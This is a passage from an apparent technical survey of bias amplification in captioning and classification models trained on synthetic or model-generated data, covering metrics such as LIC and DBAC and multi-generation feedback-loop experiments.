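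When they covered both the person and the object most closely tied to gender in the photographs, one model's score fell only from 44.4 to 37.2. They attribute much of the remaining score to the part of the model that writes the caption, though the rest of the scene was still visible.

### Replacing real images with generated ones

As people post more generated images online, future models will learn from them. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They used the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 to make a new image from each caption in COCO and in CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. They could still download about 2.8 million of the CC3M images. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real images, chosen at random, with generated ones and left the captions unchanged.

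They trained two captioning models on the versions of COCO: ClipCap, which builds on CLIP, and one they call Transformer. They tested both on real photographs, so the 0% row is the reference and the 100% row is a train-on-synthetic, test-on-real result.

| Generated images | ClipCap: LIC, gender | ClipCap: LIC, skin tone | ClipCap: wrong gender | Transformer: LIC, gender | Transformer: LIC, skin tone | Transformer: wrong gender |
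|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 5.0% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 11.0% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.7% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 12.1% |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 0.6 | 14.6% |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 4.5% | 5.3 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.6% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 11.1% |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.2% |

ClipCap's LIC for gender ends almost where it started. The Transformer's LIC doubles when 20% of the training data is synthetic, then falls with each further increase in the synthetic share and ends below its starting value. Testing the Transformer only on the 20% mixture would therefore show amplification, while testing it only on the fully synthetic set would show a reduction.

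Chen and colleagues see a trend only in ClipCap's LIC for skin tone, which rose from 1.1 to 3.1. Even this trend is uncertain, because they give no margins of error. Hirota and colleagues' 2022 test set for skin tone had only 220 captions. If Chen and colleagues used the same split, fewer than ten additional correct guesses would account for the rise.

The captions also got worse. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 31.9 to 23.8 for ClipCap and from 28.3 to 21.0 for the Transformer, mostly between 80% and 100%. LIC matches the vocabularies of the two sets of captions but not their error rates, so a model can get a lower LIC just by describing photographs badly.

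Chen and colleagues used the versions of CC3M to train OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with text. They compared groups in three ways:

- **Retrieval:** how often the model finds the right image for a caption. As the share of generated images grew, the gap between women and men narrowed on CC3M, the gap between age groups widened and the gap between skin tones stayed the same.
- **Self-similarity:** how close together the model places images of the same group. A model may crowd a group into a small region if it has seen few varied examples of it. The gaps by gender and age narrowed, and ethnicity showed no trend.
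- **Person preference:** how often an image lies closer to "a photo of a person" than to a phrase that names its group. No attribute showed a clear trend.

With two retrieval tests on COCO, this made twelve comparisons. The gap grew steadily in one, shrank steadily in three and stayed constant in one. In the other seven it moved up and down.

### Shared bias or blurred faces

One of Chen and colleagues' two explanations for these mixed results is that the real images already had the same bias. COCO shows far more men than women, and its validation set has 9,873 images of people with lighter skin but only 1,096 of people with darker skin. If Stable Diffusion has similar imbalances, replacing real images with generated ones changes little. Later evidence makes this plausible. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection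 of 400 million web images. How often gender occurred together with other content in that collection predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

On this explanation, a flat leakage score means that the generated images are about as biased as the ones they replaced. The same images could raise the score in a carefully balanced collection. The design also limits how much LIC can change, because the models learned from the same human-written captions at every level, and the experiment with covered photographs suggests that much of the leakage comes from the writing.

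The other explanation is that Stable Diffusion often blurs faces when an image contains several people. A model trained on such images gets less information about gender and age, so it may learn weaker associations with them. A falling score would then reflect lost information, and the apparent improvement would vanish once generators drew faces properly. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the defect as a useful feature. They add that Stable Diffusion stereotypes some culturally specific words, which could strengthen ethnicity bias at the same time.

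An analyst can check for lost information by testing whether the model still recognises gender. As the synthetic share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the Transformer's captions with the wrong gender rose from 11.0% to 13.2% while LIC fell, which is consistent with blurred faces hiding gender information. ClipCap's share fell from 5.0% to 4.1%, perhaps because CLIP had already learned faces from real photographs. Neither result is conclusive, because this error rate counts a caption with no gendered word as correct. Interpreting the results also requires the share of captions that name a gender, which is missing.

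### Newer generators and generated captions

The 2024 experiment used only one generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer generator, but research from 2026 shows which of the experiment's conditions still hold.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) gave four versions of Stable Diffusion gender-neutral prompts for 20 occupations. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from v1.5, 77.3% from v2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from version 3 Medium. The skew did not fall steadily with newer versions, and v1.5 was not unusual.

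Captions often name a gender, however, and the generator then usually draws the person requested, but it can still draw men and women differently. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) requested a man and a woman in the same job from the same random starting point. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and two other generators, the man tended to do the work while the woman posed for the camera. Newer generators may thus draw faces clearly enough to show gender while still linking gender to what people do. If so, a repeat of the 2024 experiment could find more amplification, though Chakraborty and colleagues trained no models on the images.

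In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave models a few captioned images as examples in the prompt, then replaced the real images with ones from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and kept the captions. For most models, the gap between the error rates for men and women shrank without any loss of caption quality. But the models' captions also named a gender less often, and Xiang and colleagues count captions that name no gender as correct, so some of the improvement may come from leaving gender out. Examples in a prompt also have a much less lasting effect on a model than training does.

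Replacing the captions has a much larger effect than replacing the images. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, kept COCO's photographs and trained the captioning model BLIP on either the human captions or more detailed ones that language models had helped to write. They calculated LIC against the human captions.

| Training captions | Average length in tokens | LIC of the training captions | LIC of BLIP's captions |
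|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

Training BLIP on FuseCap's captions instead of human ones tripled its LIC. Part of the increase may come from length, since a longer caption gives the attacker more clues even if no single sentence is more stereotyped.

The comparison in the ShareGPT4V row also depends on the reference. BLIP's LIC of 14.3 is 3.1 points below that of its training captions but 8.8 points above that of BLIP trained on human captions. Another measure contradicts the apparent reduction. It compares how often captions mention the objects present in images of men and in images of women, and the average difference rose from 24.9 points in the training captions to 30.5 in BLIP's.

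### The choice of encoder

LIC also depends on the attacker's encoder. In 2022, Hirota and colleagues tried a small LSTM network trained from scratch, the pretrained language model BERT, and BERT fine-tuned on the captions. The table gives LIC for four of their nine captioning models.

| | LSTM | BERT, as it was | BERT, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 3.7 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| UpDn | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
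| Transformer | 8.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| NIC with equalizer | 11.8 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* called LIC robust because NIC had the lowest score and the equalizer model the highest with every encoder. *Reproducibility Study of "Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning"* reran the code and reached the same conclusion. Bakr and colleagues objected that NIC amplifies bias according to one encoder and reduces it according to another, and that UpDn and the Transformer swap places in the ranking. The change of sign is weak evidence against LIC's robustness, because NIC's negative score, −0.8, is smaller in magnitude than the variation between training runs of the attacker.

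The shift in level is more serious. Replacing the LSTM with fine-tuned BERT lowered LIC for all nine models, by 2.8 to 6.5 points. BERT raised the score for human captions by about 8 points but for the models' captions by only 2 to 6, presumably because it found clues in the richer human language that the LSTM had missed. Some of the amplification measured with the LSTM was therefore due to its weaker performance on human captions.

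Using the same encoder to compare a real-trained model with a synthetic-trained one removes only the part of this shift that the models share. The shift varied by 3.7 points between models, while ClipCap's LIC for gender varied by only 1.6 points across the 2024 experiment.

Bakr and colleagues proposed an attacker that sees both the caption and the photograph, with the person covered. Across nine captioning models, its scores had an 80% correlation with how often people could guess a gender from captions of deliberately ambiguous images, while LIC scores had a 54% correlation. Nair and colleagues reject this approach because the surroundings in the photograph also reveal gender, so the score mixes bias in the image with bias in the caption.

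### A directional measure for captions

Nair and colleagues' own reply, from 2025, is Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC). It extends DPA, the directional measure for labels, to sentences. From gender to objects, the calculation starts like LIC, with an attacker that guesses gender from a masked caption. If Q is the quality of its guesses, the bias in a set of captions is

ω = Q × P(object)/P(gender)

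and DBAC compares the model's captions (M) with the human ones (H):

DBAC = (ω_M − ω_H)/(ω_M + ω_H)

The extra factor comes from Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a gender given a caption into the probability of a caption given a gender. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole sentence, so Nair and colleagues use the frequency of the object the caption mentions. For the opposite direction, from objects to gender, they mask the objects and have the attacker guess them.

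With this approximation, DBAC can be negative, which suggests less bias, even when the model's captions reveal gender as well as human captions do. If the attackers do equally well on both sets of captions but the model mentions an object half as often as people do, DBAC is (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1) = −0.33. In the direction from gender to objects, all 13 captioning models that Nair and colleagues tested had negative scores, from −0.09 to −0.76. They infer that the models became fairer in choosing objects, but some may only be naming objects less often.

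DBAC also aligns vocabularies differently from LIC. LIC turns "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into the same phrase if the model uses neither noun. DBAC substitutes the closest word that the model uses, such as "wheel" for "tire". This substitution raised the LIC score of human captions by 4% to 6% on average, so LIC's method had made human captions look less biased than they were.

Nair and colleagues tested whether DBAC detects bias in wording by selecting 300 captions in which men and women occurred equally often with each object but with different verbs. As they increased the verb imbalance from 30:20 to 45:5, DBAC's bias term rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while DPA stayed at 0.50, its value for no bias. LIC's score for the same captions indicated some bias but did not rise steadily.

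When the covering test from the work on DPA was repeated with BLIP's captions, DBAC from objects to gender rose from 0.10 to 0.33, and LIC fell from 11.3 to 0.1. As before, leakage should fall when the person is hidden, so the drop in LIC is not a failure of the metric.

The evidence that DBAC depends less than LIC on the choice of encoder is mixed. Across six encoders trained from scratch, DBAC varied 84.5% less than LIC relative to its average. This comparison overstates DBAC's advantage because the LIC scores were close to zero, which inflates their relative variation. For the captioning model Oscar, the relative variation was 32.5 for LIC and 0.2 for DBAC, but the standard deviations were similar, at about 0.020 and 0.025. The signs of the scores are better evidence. Across the six encoders, DBAC kept the same sign for each of the 13 models, whereas LIC changed sign for every model.

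Nair and colleagues analysed four pretrained encoders separately and found that DBAC was consistent among them too. But for six of the 13 models, its sign differed between the pretrained encoders and those trained from scratch. Florence, for example, scored between −0.19 and −0.06 with the encoders trained from scratch and between 0.08 and 0.12 with the pretrained ones. Nair and colleagues' claim that users can choose any encoder therefore holds only within each family. The published scores for BLIP with the same encoder are also inconsistent, at 0.0998 in the test with covered photographs and −0.0998 in the comparison of encoders.

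## Repeated training on model output: gaps over generations

The experiment with generated COCO images replaced the training images only once. If people publish a model's output and developers collect it as training data, later models keep learning from earlier ones. A small gap can then grow from one model to the next, since each is trained on the earlier one's mistakes as if they were correct. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers began to watermark their translation system's output because they feared training on it.

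Researchers simulate repeated training on model output with a chain of models, where each step is a generation. In a chain of classifiers, each classifier learns from labels that the previous one supplied. In a chain of generators, each generator learns from records that the previous one made, so the features and group sizes can drift as well as the labels.

In the hospital example, suppose each classifier reproduces its training labels perfectly for group A but misses 5% of the patients labeled positive in group B. The first classifier finds 190 of the 200 patients in group B who came back. Each later classifier trains on the previous one's predictions and misses another 5%. The tenth finds only 60% of the patients who came back (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so the equal-opportunity gap measured against the original outcomes is 0.40. An analyst who scores each classifier against its predecessor's labels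 gets a gap of 0.05 every time.

Measuring the parity gap doesn't require labels, so the analyst can compute its true value for the tenth classifier, 0.18. Comparing this with the ninth classifier's gap of 0.174 shows an increase of 0.006, but the total increase since the real labels is 0.08.

### Scoring against the previous model

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, measured this error on four collections of images:

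- ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits in red or green. The classifier has to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour is the sensitive attribute. Green digits have the positive label 70% of the time and red ones 30%.
- ColoredSVHN contains photographs of house numbers with the same task and colours.
- On the CelebA photographs, the classifier predicts whether annotators called the celebrity attractive, and the sensitive attribute is sex.
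- On the FairFace photographs, it predicts sex, and the sensitive attributes are race and age.

In the chain of classifiers, one generator trained on real images supplied all the images. A classifier trained on real labels labelled them for the first generation, and each classifier then labelled them for the next. On both digit datasets, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. On ColoredSVHN, the parity gap and the odds gap (here the larger of its two differences, not their sum) each grew by about 0.2. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance within ten generations. The CelebA classifiers were near chance from the start because the generator produced too many faces of the "unattractive" class.

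Each classifier looked almost perfectly accurate when scored against its predecessor's labels. On ColoredMNIST, its odds gap averaged less than 0.06 against those labels but grew to over 0.2 against the original labels. A developer could unknowingly score a model this way if the training and test sets come from the same freshly collected data, because the test labels then contain the previous model's errors too. Keeping a test set from before the first model prevents this. Analysts use data from real people to test classifiers trained on synthetic data for the same reason.

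The ColoredMNIST results also show that the parity gap can match the gap in the original labels even when a classifier's errors favour one group. In the published graphs, both gaps are near 0.4, although accuracy fell to about 84%. A classifier with that accuracy and equal error rates in both groups would have a gap of only 0.27, so the errors must have favoured the green digits, which the odds gap confirms.

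### Generators that lose a group

Wyllie and colleagues also chained small image generators called variational autoencoders, each trained only on its predecessor's images. Such chains undergo model collapse, in which the generators first lose rare cases and eventually produce little more than an average image. The ColoredMNIST images came to resemble an 8. A chain counted as collapsed once a classifier could no longer learn anything from its images, which happened by generation 15 on ColoredMNIST, by generation 5 on ColoredSVHN and between generations 1 and 5 on the two face datasets.

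Men make up 42% of the people in the real CelebA photographs, but their share fell to 0% in the generated ones. Once a group disappears, the parity gap in the synthetic labels is undefined because that group has no rate to compare. An analyst can still test the classifiers on real photographs, but the result is misleading. A classifier trained on the real data had an accuracy of 82%, a parity gap of 0.44 and an odds gap of 0.27. In the published graphs, the classifiers in the chain have an accuracy of at most about 60% and a parity gap below 0.2. The gap more than halved because the classifiers had become nearly useless.

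Wyllie and colleagues ran the generator chain twice on the digits. In the first run, each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. In the second, every classifier learned from labels supplied by the original classifier, which could not recognize the increasingly distorted images. The later classifiers in the second run were 10 to 20 points less accurate, but their gaps were much smaller. On ColoredMNIST, their odds gap fell to zero because they gave every image the positive label. The classifiers that learned from their predecessors ended up giving that label only to the majority group, and their odds gap was about 0.6 higher.

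The group sizes are uncertain because a classifier assigned the sex and race of the generated faces. It was 98% accurate for sex on real CelebA photographs, though it may do worse on degraded ones. For race, it was only 62% accurate on FairFace, about 80% for white faces and 45% for the others. Some of the apparent loss of non-white faces could therefore be due to classifier errors.

Wyllie and colleagues slowed the damage by making half of the training data real. They also tried filling each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and class. In the chain of classifiers on ColoredMNIST, this lowered the parity gap but raised the odds gap after generation 15. The odds gap is based on errors against the original labels, in which green digits are more often positive, so a classifier that treats the colours more equally disagrees with those labels more often.

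Their chains are a worst case, as they acknowledge, because all the synthetic data come from the immediately preceding model. Real datasets would mix the output of many models, old and new.

### Biographies rewritten by a language model

Proskurina and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from the Bias in Bios collection, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies and was trained on them, and this cycle ran for five rounds. In the "seeded" run, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so about half of the text was model-generated. In the "few-shot" run, it generated whole biographies from prompts containing three human examples.

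To test the model, Proskurina and colleagues gave it unseen human biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they subtracted the share of women it classified correctly from the share of men. Their index is the root mean square of these 28 gaps. The table also gives the model's accuracy on this task and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

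| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded: gap index | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Seeded: accuracy | 80.05 | 80.79 | 79.72 | 80.47 | 81.93 | 77.38 |
| Seeded: MMLU | 42.14 | 41.97 | 39.54 | 35.54 | 33.82 | 32.08 |
| Few-shot: gap index | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Few-shot: accuracy | 80.05 | 78.76 | 78.87 | 77.84 | 76.53 | 71.66 |
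| Few-shot: MMLU | 42.14 | 40.55 | 38.80 | 29.23 | 26.85 | 24.63 |
| Human text only: gap index | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | |
| Human text only: accuracy | 80.05 | 81.10 | 80.11 | 79.14 | 74.28 | |
| Human text only: MMLU | 42.14 | 40.31 | 38.19 | 36.29 | 34.57 | |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. They point out that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, so the model was tested on its own writing, much as a classifier might be scored against its predecessor's labels. Perplexity also improved in the run with human text only, to 12.01.

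General ability declined. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost more than half of its margin over guessing in the seeded run and all of it in the few-shot run. Most of the increase in the seeded run's gap index came in round 4, when MMLU had already fallen by nearly seven points. A variant that restarted training from the same checkpoint every round supports the conclusion better. In that variant, one round of seeded text raised the index from 13.18 to 17.51, while accuracy and MMLU did not change.

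By round 4, the run trained only on human text had an MMLU score almost as low as the seeded run's, so repeated training on biographies, regardless of their source, probably caused most of the seeded run's loss of knowledge. The human-text run's gap index never rose above its starting value, so the synthetic text is the likely cause of the wider gaps.

Some of the profession gaps that the index combines widened over five seeded rounds, while others moved erratically. For attorneys, where the alternative was paralegal, the model at first recognised men 20.5 points more often than women, and after five rounds the difference was 49.0 points. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points. The gap for physicians was 14.8, 29.0, 14.8, 5.1, 43.7 and 11.8 points in successive rounds. Because the index squares the gaps, physicians and interior designers account for about 70%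 of the increase in its square from round 3 to round 4. The index's peak of 20.37 therefore depends heavily on the physician gap, which had mostly closed again a round later.

In the few-shot run, the index rose to 18.82 and then fell almost to its starting value as accuracy dropped to 71.66%. The gaps for individual professions still changed. The gap for attorneys fell from 20.5 points to 0.2, while the gap in favour of women rose from 0.8 to 25.4 points for teachers and from 8.8 to 28.7 for nurses. A model that gives everybody in a pair of professions the same answer has no gap for that pair, so some gaps can close as a model's accuracy falls while others widen.

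Two further tests gave conflicting results for the seeded run. The SoFA score, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. On CrowS-Pairs, which matches a stereotyped sentence with a slightly altered one, the share of stereotyped choices fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

### What limits the growth

Taori and Hashimoto proved that a gap need not grow without limit. In their set-up, a data set gains m examples with human labels and k examples labelled by the latest model in every round, and the next model trains on everything so far. Their condition is that a model's predictions must resemble its training labels closely enough that the bias in the two differs by at most δ, whatever the labels are. The bias in the predictions can then never exceed that of the original human labels by more than

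δ × (m + k)/m

In a simplified version of the argument, suppose the model's bias exceeds that of the human labels by a once the chain has settled. Models with this excess supply a share k/(m + k) of the training labels, so the bias of the training labels as a whole exceeds that of the human labels by a × k/(m + k). The next model adds at most δ, and solving a = a × k/(m + k) + δ gives the formula.

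At the hospital, the classifier trained on real data had a parity gap 0.04 above that of the labels. If no later classifier adds more than this to the gap in its own training labels, and staff label half of the new records, the excess stays at or below 0.08 and the gap at or below 0.18. The limit on the gap rises to 0.30 if staff label a fifth of the records, and there is no such limit if they label none.

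Whether δ is small depends on how a model handles uncertainty. In one of their examples, a model has to label photographs of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, and two thirds of such women in the training data are nurses. A model that always gives the likelier answer will label all of them nurses. A model that samples its answers in proportion to the training data will mislabel more individual women, but it will label two thirds of them nurses, so the proportion stays stable over generations.

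In one experiment with an image dataset of animals and vehicles that was 50% dogs, the share of dogs in the predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds of retraining when models labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. The network always output its most likely label, but such networks can behave as if they were sampling labels on hard examples.

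On imSitu, the first model already amplified the bias. In activities where women made up about 70% of the people in the data, it predicted a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. Most of the amplification came from training the first model, and the feedback added five to seven points. The formula was useless here because a δ of 0.20 gives a limit above 100%. In activities dominated by men, predictions shifted towards men in the same way.

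In the third experiment, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences. When it chose words at random from the likely ones, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's upper bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can give too low a value. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data, which makes it behave more like a sampler, reduced the final average to 0.8.

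The theorem covers only chains in which the inputs stay the same and models supply the answers, so it doesn't apply to a generator that stops drawing men. It also doesn't limit the biography runs, because those added no complete human-written biographies after the start.

### Chains with mixed or opposite results

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, kept the real images in the training set and added the output of up to three recent generators. They ran ten generations on coloured digits and on CIFAR-20/100, a set of small photographs, and four on a harder set of photographs. On the digits, accuracy improved and the gaps between colours changed little, even when the original data linked colour to digit. On CIFAR-20/100, the differences between subgroups shrank for every network trained from scratch, but the smallest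 network's accuracy fell by up to 20%. Networks pretrained on a larger dataset lost accuracy faster, and more of them became less fair.

Zhang and colleagues define equal opportunity as 1 minus the average gap, so higher scores are fairer, whereas for the gaps above, lower is fairer. Their "disparate impact" is not a parity measure, because it compares how often the network classifies each subgroup correctly, not how often each subgroup gets a positive outcome. The subgroups on CIFAR-20/100 are kinds of object, so those results are weak evidence about people.

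They suggest that the bias in each generation equals the previous bias multiplied by a factor that depends on the data, the network and the quality of the generator. The bias grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The formula can fit any result unless these influences are measured, but it explains why the experiments need not agree.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation*, found that even the direction of change can differ between models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of real biographies and ones it had generated, many of them from deliberately biased prompts. With more synthetic text, the model got better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but more for men.

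In a version with repeated training, half of each round's data came from prompts that did not mention gender. The gap in recommended pay widened from round to round, as recommendations rose for men and fell for women. Accuracy on professions eventually declined for both sexes, not only for the group affected first.

Li and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced half of a much larger data set for GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. The model recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and it selected women for jobs more often. The researchers suggest that its earlier training to be fair had made it sensitive to gender.

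With neutral prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, but the model still became worse at recognising women's professions. Counting the groups would not have predicted this outcome.

### What leakage would add

None of these five studies appears to report a leakage test. For a single yes-or-no prediction, the test would add little, because the best attacker's accuracy follows from the parity gap. The test could still help identify failing models if the analyst matches accuracy. On ColoredMNIST, the original labels have a parity gap of 0.40, so an attacker can guess the colour from them 70% of the time. A classifier that labels every digit positive has a leakage of 50%, an apparent reduction of 20 points. But it is right for only half of the digits, and flipping half of the original labels at random to match that accuracy also brings leakage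 to 50%, so the reduction after matching is zero. Matching on F1 instead would leave a reduction of 6.7 points, so even the corrected test can show a reduction for a broken classifier.

Leakage would be more informative than the equal-opportunity index for the biographies, because the index covers only the choice between two professions, whereas an attacker could search the whole text for differences between men and women, as LIC does for captions. The analyst would have to hide names, pronouns and other gendered words, and train a new attacker on each generation's biographies, since one trained on the human text might do badly on later generations merely because the style had changed. The analyst would then subtract the leakage of the original human biographies from each generation's score, since subtracting the previous generation's would again hide slow growth.

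The seeded biographies could take their gender labels from the people whose opening lines they continue. The few-shot biographies don't continue anyone's opening lines, so the analyst would have to read the gender from the pronouns before hiding them. In a chain like the one on CelebA, the test would eventually become impossible, because an attacker cannot learn to tell men from women once the generator stops producing men.
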